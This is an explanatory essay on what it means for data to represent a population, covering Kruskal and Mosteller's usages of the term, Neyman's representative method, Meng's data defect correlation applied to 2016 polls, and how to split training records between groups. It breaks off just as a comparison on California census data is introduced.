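# Data representativity in machine learning and AI systems used to study populations

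## What it means for data to represent a population

Data representativity is how well a dataset stands for a stated population for a stated purpose. Statisticians have debated since the 1890s how to learn about a whole country from a part of it. The debate has moved into machine learning because researchers, governments and companies now use trained models to describe groups of people, for example to estimate how many have had a vaccine, where the poor live or what voters think. The data behind these descriptions come from only some of the people in each group, and often nobody deliberately selected those people.

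*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) discusses a model that Machado and co-workers built to predict suicide attempts among US adults. The data came from a national health survey that had deliberately over-recruited Black people, Hispanic people and adults aged 18 to 24. Machado's team weighted the records, counting some more than others so that the totals matched the civilian population, and described the result as a representative sample.

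Suppose the model assigns a high risk of attempting suicide to people with a certain medical history. This prediction applies to adults outside the survey only if the link between that history and later attempts is the same for them as for participants. Weighting by age and race ensures this only if age and race account for the differences between participants and everyone else. People too depressed to answer the door belong to the population but are missing from the data, and counting age groups will not reveal their absence. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some want people to be sampled with known probabilities, some want every group covered, some rely on corrections made afterwards, and some hold that resemblance between data and population is never enough by itself.

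### Populations, frames and datasets

The target population is the set of people a claim is about. To sample from it, a survey researcher needs a sampling frame, which is a list or map to draw from, such as a population register, a set of telephone numbers or the addresses in a district. Frames leave people out. For example, a register of private addresses omits people who live in hostels. Selection is everything that decides who ends up in the data, whether or not a researcher planned it, including the random draw, missing addresses, refusals to answer and deleted accounts. Much of the data used in machine learning is collected without a sampling frame but is still subject to selection.

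Training data are the examples used to set a model's parameters. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, explains that some of a trained model's error is unavoidable because its training data are only a sample of the inputs it could receive. Developers usually hold back some of their examples as test data and score the finished model on them. If the test data come from the same collection as the training data, a good score shows that the model works on data like those in the collection, but not that it works on the target population. Torralba and Efros found in 2011, as Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recount, that an image classifier did worse on test images after training images with different biases were added. A test score therefore partly measures how similar the training and test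 data are.

A validation sample is a set of cases with known true values that a researcher uses to measure a model's errors. It differs from the "validation set" that engineers use to tune a model's settings. To support a claim about a population, the cases must come from the material to which the researcher applies the model, not just from wherever labelled examples were easiest to get.

### Which data have to stand for whom

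Some researchers estimate a quantity from digital traces, the records people leave by using phones, websites and social media. The accounts in the data then have to represent the target population. An estimate of public opinion from posts on Twitter (now X) misses adults who have no account or who read but never post, and it may count one person with three accounts three times. Mislove and co-workers compared Twitter users with the American population in 2011 and concluded from mismatches in geography, gender and race that the users were not representative. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard point out that it is easier to show that data are unrepresentative than to show that they are representative. One mismatch is enough to reject a dataset, but a dataset that matches the population on three traits may still differ from it on others.

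Some researchers use a model to label texts or images and then count the labels. They might have it sort a million reader comments into hostile and civil ones, or sort satellite photographs of villages by apparent wealth. In the first case, the comments must represent the population the researcher wants to describe, and the hand-labelled comments used to train and check the model must represent the million. The second requirement is easy to overlook. If 20 per cent of the comments are hostile, and the model catches nine in ten of those but also flags one in ten of the civil ones, it will label 26 per cent as hostile. The researcher can detect and correct this overestimate only with error rates measured on comments of the same kind.

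A simulated respondent is a language model told to answer a survey as a described person, such as a 60-year-old farmer in Ohio. Researchers repeat this for thousands of descriptions and tabulate the answers. Although nobody selects any people, the results depend on at least two samples, the descriptions and the text used to train the model. The descriptions must match the population's proportions, which researchers can ensure by using a census table. The training text, together with developers' later adjustments to the model, must contain enough of what Ohio farmers think for the answers to resemble theirs. Nobody collected that text as a sample of farmers, and people who write a lot online contribute more of it. To check the simulated answers, researchers need answers from real members of the group, and those members must also be representative of it.

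### Six meanings of one phrase

In *Representative sampling*, the first of four papers on the phrase "representative sample", the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller (1979) studied what writers meant by it. They found six usages, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard summarise and match with examples from machine learning.

The emptiest use of "representative" is as praise, with nothing to support the claim. The documentation of a 2021 dataset of questions about time, drawn from Wikipedia, describes it as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information" but gives no reason to believe this. At the other extreme, a writer uses the word loosely at first but later specifies the sampling method, which lets readers check the claim. Kruskal and Mosteller recommended this usage over the rest. For example, the American National Comorbidity Survey, a study of mental illness, announced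 a nationally representative sample. *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Zhao, 2020) reports that the sample was drawn at random in several stages from geographical areas. The records were then weighted because men made up 47.5 per cent of the core sample but 49.1 per cent of the country.

"Representative" can also describe a miniature of the population, a sample in which every subgroup has the same share as in the population. This is probably what most people have in mind, but it is hard to achieve. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 possible combinations, so a sample of 1,000 people cannot include one person of each. Yang and co-workers ran into this problem in 2020 when they tried to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They could balance one attribute at a time, but balancing race and gender together left too few pictures in some categories.

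Absence of selective forces is a different idea, although writers often conflate the two. It concerns how people got into the sample rather than the sample's makeup. A lottery among all the patients of a hospital meets the condition even if it happens to pick too many men. A questionnaire left in the waiting room fails it even if equal numbers of men and women respond, because patients with time to spare or a complaint to make are more likely to fill it in.

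A typical case, such as an average household or a model specimen, can represent a group. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) uses the example of *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. Helen and Robert Lynd wanted a city as representative as possible of American life. They chose one with few Black and foreign-born residents, though they admitted this made it unusual, and then left Black residents out of the results. Newspapers treated the book as a portrait of the nation. The Lynds' judgment of what was typical depended on a picture of America they had formed before collecting any data.

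The last usage is coverage, which means that every relevant kind of person or thing is present, in whatever proportion. For one benchmark, collectors of underwater photographs wanted many kinds of scene and many ways water spoils a picture, regardless of how common each was at sea. Machine learning researchers strongly favour this meaning. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 140 papers that introduced datasets at two large conferences in 2021 and found that 93 used "representative" to mean coverage, 25 used it to mean a miniature of the population, and 12 claimed representativity without support (a paper could use several meanings). A survey statistician and a machine learning engineer can therefore both call a dataset representative in good faith and mean conflicting properties.

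### Three concepts that can be measured

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard propose to replace the six usages with three concepts that researchers can check with numbers. Reflection means that the sample has the same distribution as the target population. Coverage means that the sample contains the population's variety. Representatives are single observations that stand for a group, such as its average or most common member. The miniature becomes reflection and the typical case becomes a representative, while absence of selective forces can serve either reflection or coverage, depending on the study's aim. They drop the unsupported claim because it contains nothing to measure. Kruskal and Mosteller accepted a vague word if a description of the sampling followed. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard want the concept stated first, which seems right because a description of the procedure is of limited use to readers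 who do not know what the procedure was meant to achieve.

An example shows how far the concepts diverge. In a town of 100,000 adults, 90 per cent speak language A at home and 10 per cent speak language B. Forty per cent of the A speakers and 80 per cent of the B speakers support a new tax, or 44 per cent of all adults in the town.

A researcher interviews 90 A speakers and 10 B speakers, chosen at random within each group. The sample matches the town's mix of languages, and on average it will give the correct figure of 44 per cent support for the tax. It shows almost nothing about the B speakers, because an estimate from ten people can easily be wrong by 25 percentage points in either direction. If the purpose requires, say, 50 people from each group, this sample fails on coverage. A second researcher interviews 50 of each. The likely error for the B speakers falls to about 11 points, but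 the plain average across the sample is now 60 per cent, far from the true figure for the town. Counting each A speaker 1.8 times and each B speaker 0.2 times brings the average back to 44 per cent, but the researcher can do this only because the true language shares are known. A journalist interviews one typical speaker of each language. The A speaker opposes the tax and the B speaker supports it, like most of their groups. Both represent their groups fairly, but averaging their answers gives 50 per cent support and doesn't show how divided each group is.

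A claim that a sample reflects a population must also specify which traits it reflects. Suppose a group that campaigns for the tax recruits 90 A speakers and 10 B speakers from its own mailing list. The language shares match the town's perfectly, but nearly everyone in the sample supports the tax. Matching the population on one trait makes a sample match on another only to the extent that the first trait accounts for the second among the people sampled.

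### From a representative sample to a representative method

Official statisticians faced this problem in 1895, when Anders Kiaer, the first director of Norway's statistical office, told the International Statistical Institute in Berne that a carefully chosen part of a population could show the whole in miniature. Brewer's *The First Controversy* describes a hostile reception, in which nearly everyone present believed that only a full census gave useful information. One critic, Georg von Mayr, demanded "no calculations when observations can be made", as quoted in Kalton's *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling* (2023).

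*Den repræsentative undersøgelsesmethode* (Kiaer, 1976), an 1897 paper reissued with an English translation, explains how Kiaer built his miniatures of the population. For a study of income, he used the census forms of selected districts and took only men of certain ages, five years apart, whose surnames began with certain letters. A surname's first letter seemed to have no connection with class or occupation, so he expected the rule to work like drawing lots. For a study of living conditions, which covered about 80,000 adults, enumerators in the countryside followed set routes and were told to visit rich and poor houses as well as middling ones. Kiaer then compared both samples with the census and found that they agreed well on occupation. For example, farmers made up 21.3 per cent of rural men in the census and 20.7 per cent in the income sample.

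The comparison also revealed unintended selection. Among men in the towns, 60 per cent of the living-conditions sample were married, against 53 per cent in the census. Between the ages of 25 and 30, the figures were 61 and 47 per cent. Kiaer suspected that enumerators had trouble finding young single men at home. Older men tended to round their ages to 60 or 70, so the seemingly neutral rule of selecting those aged 62 and 67 missed those who did.

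Kiaer could find these errors because the census had counted marriages and ages. For traits outside the census, he had only an analogy: if samples from a small barrel and a large one always show the same contents, one may study the small barrel and draw conclusions about the large one. Chasalow and Levy call this ideal universal representativeness, meaning that the sample matches the population on every variable, and observe that no one could ever check it. Kiaer's living-conditions survey was meant to inform a law on disability insurance, and Kalton reports that he eventually admitted to having seriously underestimated the extent of disability. Critics had attacked the survey's design and analysis as well as its sample, so it is unclear which was at fault. Large representative surveys disappeared from Norway afterwards.

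Zhao finds two separable ideas in Kiaer's work: a selection procedure that leaves no room for preference, and a sample that looks like the population. Other statisticians developed each separately. Lucien March suggested randomization in 1903. Brewer recounts that by 1925 the International Statistical Institute had accepted sampling but let investigators choose between random and purposive selection. Purposive selection meant picking units so that the sample's averages matched known averages for the country.

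In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, the Polish statistician Neyman (1934) argued against choosing a sample to match known population averages. His main example was a sample that Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had taken from the Italian census of 1921. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the averages of seven characteristics matched those of Italy. The averages of other characteristics often did not match, and the spread of values matched even less well, including for the original seven. Gini and Galvani came to doubt that "a generally representative sample" had any precise meaning.

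Neyman thought that it could have one, but he offered a definition of something else. He defined a representative *method*. Let *X* be the unknown population figure, such as an average income, and let the researcher compute from any sample *S* a lower limit *X*₁(*S*) and an upper limit *X*₂(*S*). The method is representative if

P[ *X*₁(*S*) ≤ *X* ≤ *X*₂(*S*) ] ≥ ε

for a level ε fixed in advance, such as 0.99, whatever the population is like. The probability refers to repeated draws by the same method. Random sampling can meet the condition, because the draw itself supplies the probabilities. Purposive selection cannot, because its accuracy rests on a hypothesis about how the unknown characteristic varies with the known ones, and nobody can test that hypothesis without the extensive inquiry that the sample was supposed to replace. Neyman granted that a purposive sample might turn out perfect,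 and put this down to the investigator's intuition and good luck. The 29 huge districts made matters worse, in his view, like a gambler who stakes a hundred pounds on a single bet. For a survey of Polish workers he recommended small units and many of them: 1,621 districts drawn at random from 123,383, after a division of the country into 113 strata, or layers, so that each contributed its part.

Neyman's definition does not guarantee that any particular sample will resemble the population. In the town with two languages, about one in seventeen simple random samples of 100 adults will contain five or fewer B speakers, at most half their share of the population. The sampling method is still representative in Neyman's sense, even though those samples match the population poorly. The definition also allows researchers to deliberately sample some groups more heavily than others, as long as they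 know each person's chance of selection and adjust for it.

The probabilities in Neyman's condition come from a sampling procedure, and no such procedure produced a collection of ten million posts or the text used to train a language model. People selected themselves into these datasets, for reasons the data mostly do not record. Such a dataset may still reflect the population on the traits that someone has checked, or cover its main groups. But claims about unchecked traits require an assumption about selection, of the kind Gini and Galvani made about their 29 districts.

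## The view that claims about a population need known chances of selection

Survey statisticians in Neyman's tradition choose people at random, so they don't need an assumption like Gini and Galvani's. If a computer picks 1,000 names at random from a complete register, nothing about a person affects their chance of selection. This includes age and income, which a researcher might think to check, as well as temper, debts and opinions on questions nobody has asked yet.

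A random sample can still differ from the population, but only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large the difference is likely to be. If a share *p* of the population supports a tax, the shares found in repeated random samples of *n* people vary around *p* with a standard deviation of about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), known as the standard error. For 1,000 people and an evenly divided population, it is 1.6 percentage points. About 95 per cent of samples give a share within two standard errors of *p*, so the researcher can report a margin of error of roughly 3 points. The size of the population hardly matters. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) compares this to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough however large the pot, provided the cook has stirred it well.

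Some evidence suggests that random selection makes a practical difference. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) reviews comparisons between random samples and quota samples, in which interviewers fill a set number of places for each group but choose the people themselves. Early comparisons found similar results, but their random samples had low response rates. In later studies, the results of the two methods diverged as the random sample's response rate rose. The early samples may therefore have agreed only because they missed the same people.

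### Weighting by one over the chance of selection

As Neyman's definition allows, the chances of selection can be unequal, provided that the researcher knows them and none is zero.

In a hypothetical village of 400 homes, half the homes have one adult and half have two, which makes 600 adults. A researcher draws 100 homes at random and interviews one adult in each, tossing a coin where there are two. An adult living alone has a 1 in 4 chance of an interview, and an adult in a couple has a 1 in 8 chance. Half of the people living alone feel lonely, as do a fifth of the others, so 180 of the 600 adults, or 30 per cent, are lonely. A typical sample contains 50 people from each kind of home. In that sample, 25 of the people living alone and 10 of the others feel lonely, so the unweighted average is 35 per cent.

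The researcher corrects the distortion by weighting each answer by one over that person's chance of selection. People living alone count 4 times and the others 8 times. The lonely people in the sample stand for 25 × 4 + 10 × 8 = 180 villagers, and the whole sample stands for 50 × 4 + 50 × 8 = 600, which gives the correct 30 per cent. This works for any trait, because someone with a 1 in 8 chance of selection appears in one in eight samples and counts as eight people each time, so across all samples they count as one person on average.

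Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, describe two standard versions of the calculation. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides the weighted total by the known population size, and the Hájek estimator divides it by the sum of the weights. In the village, both divisors are 600. Uneven weights make an estimate noisier. By a formula usually credited to the statistician Leslie Kish, the 100 village interviews give the same precision as 100/(1 + CV²) equally weighted ones, where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Here that is 90 interviews, a modest loss of precision in exchange for removing the bias.

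Weighting cannot make up for leaving out people who had no chance of selection, such as villagers without a home. Wrong guesses about the chances can also distort the results. If someone's true chance is 1 in 1,000 and the researcher puts it at 1 in 10,000, that person's answer will count ten times as much as it should. Researchers estimate unknown chances with models, including machine learning models, as in *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025). They must then assume that people with the same observed traits do not differ in other ways that affect both whether they take part and how they answer.

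### The exact error of a sample mean

Meng gave a formula for the error of a sample mean that holds however people got into the data, even when nobody controlled their chances of selection. He worked on the problem after an agency asked him whether to trust a survey of 5 per cent of a population or administrative records covering 80 per cent.

Take a population of *N* people. Let *G* be the value of interest for each person, for example 1 for someone who supports a candidate and 0 for anyone else. Let *R* be 1 for each person in the data and 0 for everyone else. The average of *R* across the population is then *f*, the share of the population recorded. The sample mean is the sum of *G* over the recorded people, divided by their number. Dividing both of these by *N* turns them into population averages:

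sample mean = mean(*RG*) / *f*

Subtracting the true population mean gives the error:

error = [mean(*RG*) − *f* × mean(*G*)] / *f*

The expression in brackets is the covariance of *R* and *G* across the whole population. It is positive if people with high values are more likely to be in the data. A covariance equals the correlation between two variables multiplied by both their standard deviations. Because *R* is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Write ρ for the correlation and σ for the standard deviation of *G*, and the error becomes

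error = ρ × √(*f*(1 − *f*)) × σ / *f* = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

The correlation ρ is the data defect correlation. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty.

The algebra can be checked on a population of ten people, five of whom support a candidate. Four of the ten answer a poll, and three of those four are supporters, so the poll shows 75 per cent support instead of 50. Here mean(*RG*) is 0.3 and *f* × mean(*G*) is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The covariance is the difference, 0.1, and dividing it by *f* gives the error of 0.25. The data defect correlation is 0.41, and multiplying it by √((1 − *f*)/*f*), which is 1.22, and by the standard deviation of *G*, which is 0.5, also gives 0.25.

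The derivation does not assume that chance played any part in selection, so the identity applies equally to a lottery, a web poll and a tax register. *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"* (Meng, 2022) points out that the identity does require the recorded values to be true and everyone in the data to belong to the population.

The identity also shows how random selection limits error. In a simple random sample, ρ is zero on average, and its typical size is about 1/√*N*. For the 137 million Americans who voted in 2016, that is less than 0.0001, and the same draw keeps ρ this small for every question. Meng thinks it would take "a miracle" for a self-selected sample to have a ρ this small.

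### The 2016 election

Elections are useful here because the true result becomes known. Meng used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 Americans, mostly recruited from volunteer panels. He kept the 35,829 respondents who had voted according to public records, compared their answers with the result in each state, and solved the identity for ρ. For voting for Donald Trump, ρ averaged about −0.0045 across the states and Washington DC, so Trump's voters were slightly less likely to be in the data.

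He then asked what a correlation of about that size, −0.005, would do to all the polls of the campaign put together. By his own "guesstimate" they recorded at most 1 per cent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. For a nearly even race σ is 0.5, and

error = −0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 = −0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

The pooled polls would put Trump's share about 2.5 points too low.

Meng expresses the damage as an effective sample size, the number of randomly selected people who would give an equally accurate answer. A simple random sample of *m* people has an expected squared error of about σ²/*m*. Setting this equal to the square of the error above and solving for *m* gives

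*m* = *f* / ((1 − *f*) × ρ²) = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 404

So an estimate from 2.3 million answers is only about as accurate as one from 400 random answers, a 99.98 per cent reduction in effective sample size. Kish's formula would not reflect this reduction because, as Kawano and colleagues explain, it measures only the noise that uneven weights add, not selection bias.

A correlation of −0.005 is not negligible. When the data include 1 per cent of an evenly split electorate, it means that 0.95 per cent of Trump's voters answered and 1.05 per cent of everyone else did, so Trump's voters were about a tenth less likely to answer. Even if only one side had answered, the correlation would have been only about 0.1 in absolute value, so small values are normal when *f* is small.

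The figure of 400 is best read as an illustration. It applies a correlation from one online survey to hundreds of other polls, and it is for unweighted averages, whereas pollsters weight their data. It also depends on the choice of population. If the target population is actual voters rather than eligible voters, and the gap in response is still 0.1 points, Meng gets 1,156, which is also a tiny fraction of 2.3 million.

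### Why the error outgrows the margin

The usual standard error of a sample mean is about σ × √((1 − *f*)/*n*). If we divide the actual error by it, σ and 1 − *f* cancel, and since *n*/*f* is the population size, what remains is

error / standard error ≈ ρ × √*N*

Under random selection, the correlation ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, which offsets the growth in √*N* and keeps the error around one standard error. Survey researchers can therefore normally ignore population size. If ρ stays fixed, the ratio of the error to the standard error grows with the square root of the population size, which Meng calls the law of large populations. For 232 million eligible voters and a correlation of 0.005, the error is 76 standard errors, while a conventional 95 per cent interval allows for about two.

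He tested the law on the states by plotting each state's error, measured in standard errors, against its number of voters, both on logarithmic scales. The slope should be 0.5 if the correlation is fixed and zero if selection is random. It was 0.44 for Trump (standard error 0.09) and 0.15 for Hillary Clinton (standard error 0.16), which is compatible with zero. The usual confidence intervals for Trump's share contained the true result only in Washington DC, Hawaii and Vermont.

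A large population does not in itself make a survey's estimates less accurate. A national survey samples roughly the same share of people in each state, so its samples are larger in larger states. If Trump's voters are a tenth less likely than other voters to answer in every state, the estimate for an evenly split state will be off by the same 2.5 points whether the state is small or large, though the margin of error will be smaller in a large state.

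This is also what Meng means by "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". A larger sample shrinks a poll's margin of error but not its bias, so the researcher with the most data has the least reason to suspect the estimate. Suppose a poll is biased by 2.5 points. With 1,000 respondents, the margin is 3 points and will include the true value about two times in three. With 10,000, the margin is 1 point and will include it about once in a thousand times. With 2.3 million, the margin is under 0.07 of a point and will almost never include it.

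*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the exercise with the same survey's 60,000 respondents from 2024. Before weighting, the 4,222 answers from Texas estimated Trump's share only as accurately as 19 random answers would have, and the 88 answers from Wyoming only as accurately as 17. The two figures are close because Chooi applied one average correlation to every state and the survey had sampled a similar share of both states. To match the accuracy of 1,000 random answers in Pennsylvania, the survey would have needed about 130,000 respondents there instead of 2,503.

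A large dataset does help when it covers a large share of the population, *f*. In a survey that invites 1 per cent of a population and gets answers from 60 per cent of them, √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is about 13. For records covering 80 per cent of the population, it is 0.5. The records therefore give the more accurate average unless their data defect correlation is more than 26 times that of the survey. Meng judges that the records would probably be more accurate. If they covered only half the population, the threshold would fall to 13 times, and he would no longer be confident of this.

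### What the identity cannot settle

Researchers cannot compute the data defect correlation from a dataset alone, because everyone in it has *R* = 1 and there is no one to compare them with. They can learn its value only when another source gives the true figure, as with election results or the official vaccination counts that later allowed a disputed test of large health surveys. Otherwise they can borrow a value from a similar case. Chooi corrected the raw 2024 answers with the average correlation from 2016 and cut the typical error in Trump's state shares from 13 points to 5. The raw shares were so far off partly because they counted undecided people and non-voters. The correction worked because the bias had changed little in eight years, which no one could have known before the votes were counted.

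The correlation also varies between questions in the same dataset, so a dataset that is accurate on one question may be badly wrong on another. Meng's *Big Data and Small Surveys* reports that the same respondents produced a correlation of −0.0045 for Trump in 2016 and −0.0002 for Clinton. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs et al., 2026) found similar variation in a long-running US election survey. It used a statistical model to estimate a different correlation, between reluctance to take part and particular answers, which ranged from about zero to about 0.5. The correlation was 0.19 for views on unemployment, and could not be distinguished from zero for trust in the media or views on the death penalty.

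Non-response is the most serious problem for this view. A researcher who draws names by lottery knows each person's chance of being invited, but nobody knows each person's chance of answering, and the chance of ending up in the data is the product of the two. Suppose a perfect lottery invites voters in an evenly split country, and 57 per cent of one candidate's supporters answer against 63 per cent of the other's. The first candidate's share among those who answer is 47.5 per cent, the same 2.5-point error as in the pooled polls. Meng considers genuine probability samples "extremely rare" and recommends treating the theory as an aspiration. Kawano and colleagues report that falling response rates have also made it more expensive to attempt such samples.

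A random invitation still gives the researcher more to work with than a web poll does. The researcher knows how many people failed to answer and often where they live, can send interviewers back to a sample of them, and can calculate the largest error that non-response could cause. Chooi cites a calculation by the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski in which a poll with a reported error of about 3 per cent has an error of about 49 per cent once they allow for any possible leaning among non-respondents. Nearly everyone who uses a modern poll therefore relies on some assumption about the people who did not answer. The strict form of the view, in which only random selection justifies a claim about the population, would rule out most surveys now in use. A weaker form is still defensible, in which random invitation removes one source of selection completely and makes the others easier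 to study.

### Prediction and machine learning

The identity also applies to test scores. Let *G* be 1 if an image classifier labels an image correctly and 0 if not, and let *R* be 1 if the image is in the test set and 0 if not. The sample mean is then the test score, and the population mean is the model's accuracy on all the images it could be given in use. Goldman and Tsotsos argue on this basis that scores on images gathered from the web are unreliable evidence of safety. If images the model labels correctly are twice as likely to enter the test set as those it mislabels, a model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent will score about 95 per cent, whether the set holds a thousand images or a billion.

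They also calculate that a tester who wants to be within 5 points of the truth must test on half of all possible images. This goes too far, because it fixes the correlation at 0.1, a value that cannot occur in a balanced case when the test set is a tiny fraction of the population. They are right on the more modest point that nobody can put a useful limit on the error without knowing how collectors chose the images. They allow exceptions. For example, all the X-rays that one hospital takes in a year could serve as a random sample for that hospital if its images change little from year to year, but not for neighbouring hospitals.

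*On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (2026) explains how a known sampling design solves the problem for any learning algorithm. If a researcher draws *n* people at random from a population of *N* and trains the model on *n*₁ of them, also chosen at random, everyone outside the training set has the same chance, (*n* − *n*₁)/(*N* − *n*₁), of being among the held-out cases. The average error on those cases is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average error on everyone the model did not train on. If the chances of selection are unequal, a researcher estimating a total for the people outside the sample weights each sampled person by 1/*p* − 1, where *p* is that person's chance of selection. In the village those weights are 3 and 7, and the 100 people interviewed represent the 500 who were not.

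National statistical offices have begun to use machine learning predictions in their estimates. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) treats probability samples as the principled basis for these estimates, but warns that the standard margin of error can fail when the model's prediction error outweighs sampling variation.

Researchers can also sample records at random. Suppose a model labels a million reader comments, and researchers label a simple random sample of 1,000 by hand. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) describes how to combine the two sets of labels and calculate the effective number of observations, which rises with the model's accuracy and would reach the full million if the model were perfect. However, this number measures the precision of estimates about the comments. If researchers want to describe the public, the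 identity applies again, with *R* = 1 for the people who wrote the comments.

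## The view that training data should cover every group

Errors about individual people can cancel out in a poll, which produces one number for a whole population, but not in a predictive model, which produces a number for each person. For example, a hospital's model could predict the right total number of sepsis cases and still miss most of the cases among patients under 30.

One view is that training data should cover every group, whatever the proportions. *Training Data Tell Us a Lot* (2025), from the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research, argues that medical tools cannot be expected to work well for people who are "grossly under-represented" in the training data. Engineers apply the same idea to situations. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners, more than half of them in the car industry and other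 safety-critical work. The practitioners judged representativeness by whether the data covered the situations in which a system must behave safely. For example, a car must stop for a child on an icy road, however rare that is in ordinary traffic.

### One thousand records, two purposes

Suppose 90 per cent of a population belongs to group A and 10 per cent to group B. A researcher can collect 1,000 records and must decide how many to draw at random from each group. The value of interest, say hours of sleep, has a variance of 1 within each group.

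If the researcher wants the population mean, they weight the two groups' averages by 0.9 and 0.1. An average of *n* records has a variance of 1/*n*, and multiplying it by a share multiplies its variance by the share squared:

variance of the mean = 0.9²/*n*_A + 0.1²/*n*_B

If the researcher wants to predict each person's hours of sleep, the simplest model predicts the average of that person's group in the data. Its expected squared error for a member of a group is 1, which this model cannot avoid because people in the group differ, plus 1/*n* for the error in the estimated average. Only the second part depends on the data. Across the population it comes to

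average prediction error = 0.9/*n*_A + 0.1/*n*_B

The shares are no longer squared. An error in the estimated average for group B shifts the estimated population mean by only a tenth of that error, but it shifts the prediction for every member of B by the full amount.

| Records from A / B | Variance of population mean | Average prediction error | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
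| 900 / 100 | 0.00100 | 0.0020 | 0.0011 | 0.010 |
| 750 / 250 | 0.00112 | 0.0016 | 0.0013 | 0.004 |
| 500 / 500 | 0.00164 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.002 |

The split that mirrors the population is best for estimating the mean. For prediction, the average error is a fifth lower with the 750/250 split than with the mirrored split, even though nine-tenths of the people in that average belong to A. Taking 150 records away from A raises its error only slightly, because 750 remain, while B's error falls by more than half. An equal split gives the same average error as the mirrored one, but B's error is a fifth of what it was and A's is nearly double.

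At the best split, moving another record from one group to the other does not reduce the error. For prediction, an extra record from a group with population share γ and *n* records reduces the average error by about γ/*n*². These reductions are equal when *n* is proportional to √γ, so the best split for groups with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 is 3 to 1. For estimating the mean, the reduction is γ²/*n*², so *n* should be proportional to γ.

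All these errors are tiny compared with the unavoidable error of 1, because the model has to learn only one number per group. If it had to learn twenty numbers per group, these errors would be roughly twenty times as large. For group B under the mirrored split, the error would be about 0.2, which is no longer negligible.

The example also assumes that the model learns each group separately, so that records from A contain no information about B. This assumption makes the case for covering every group as strong as possible, but it is often false. A model that predicts sleep from age and working hours can learn a good deal about one group from the other's records.

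### When groups share what a model learns

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula that allows for sharing. If the data contain *n* records, of which *n*_g come from group *g*, the expected error for that group is approximately

error for *g* ≈ σ_g² / *n*_g^*p* + τ_g² / *n*^*q* + δ_g

The first term is the error that only the group's own records can reduce, the second is the error that records from any group can reduce, and δ_g is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The exponents *p* and *q* determine how fast the first two terms fall as records are added. In the allocation example, σ_g, *p* and δ_g are all 1 and τ_g is zero.

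Most real cases lie between separate learning and complete sharing. Suppose income rises with schooling at the same rate in two groups, but one group starts from a lower level. Records from both groups help estimate the rate, but only a group's own records help estimate its starting level. For a linear model of this kind, Rolf and colleagues derive an error with two terms, one for the starting level that scales with 1/*n*_g and another that shrinks as the total *n* grows.

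Under their formula, the split that minimises the average error gives each group a share of the records proportional to

(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(*p*+1))

With *p* = 1 and equal values of σ, this again gives the 75/25 split. The second and third terms of the error do not affect the split, because the total number of records is fixed. If σ is the same for all groups, any group smaller than the average group should get at least its population share of the records. Even a developer who cares only about average accuracy therefore cannot neglect small groups on the grounds that they count for little.

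How much extra a small group should get depends on the exponent *p*. For a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population, the formula gives 25 per cent of the records when *p* is 1, 19 per cent when *p* is 0.5 and only 12 per cent when *p* is 0.1. Rolf and colleagues estimated the exponents for each group by training models on many splits of five datasets. For pictures of animals and vehicles, the exponents were about 0.5, and pictures from the other group had almost no measurable value. For photographs of skin lesions, book reviews, records of online students and American incomes, the exponents ranged from 0.02 to 0.21. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the first term takes about a thousand times as many records from the group. The researchers warn that their estimates were unstable, but the results suggest that the allocation example overstates what a small group usually gains from more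 records of its own.

The results that do not depend on the fitted formula are more reliable. On all five datasets, the average error hardly changed over a wide middle range of splits. In the skin-lesion data, it rose sharply only when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20 per cent of the training images; they were 43 per cent of the population studied. Each group's error could change considerably over the same range, so a developer can often favour the worse-served group without raising the average error much. Giving the small group's records more weight during training helped most when the group was nearly absent, but less than a better split would have. It also made the predictions for book reviews worse.

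Finding the best split in advance is harder. Rolf and colleagues simulated a developer who fits the formula to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half of history books and half of fantasy, and then uses it to plan a larger collection. Averaged over ten trials, models trained on the planned collections had lower error on the worse-off genre than those trained on an equal split or population proportions, without higher overall error. But for a collection of 40,000 reviews, the share that the formula assigned to one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82 per cent, depending on the pilot sample.

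### A comparison on census data

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared reflection and coverage using US Census Bureau records of 195,665 working Californians. They trained linear models to predict the logarithm of a person's income from age, working hours, education, sex, race and four other traits. In each of five rounds, they set aside a fifth of the records for testing and drew samples of 31,306 people, 20 per cent of the remaining records, in three ways.

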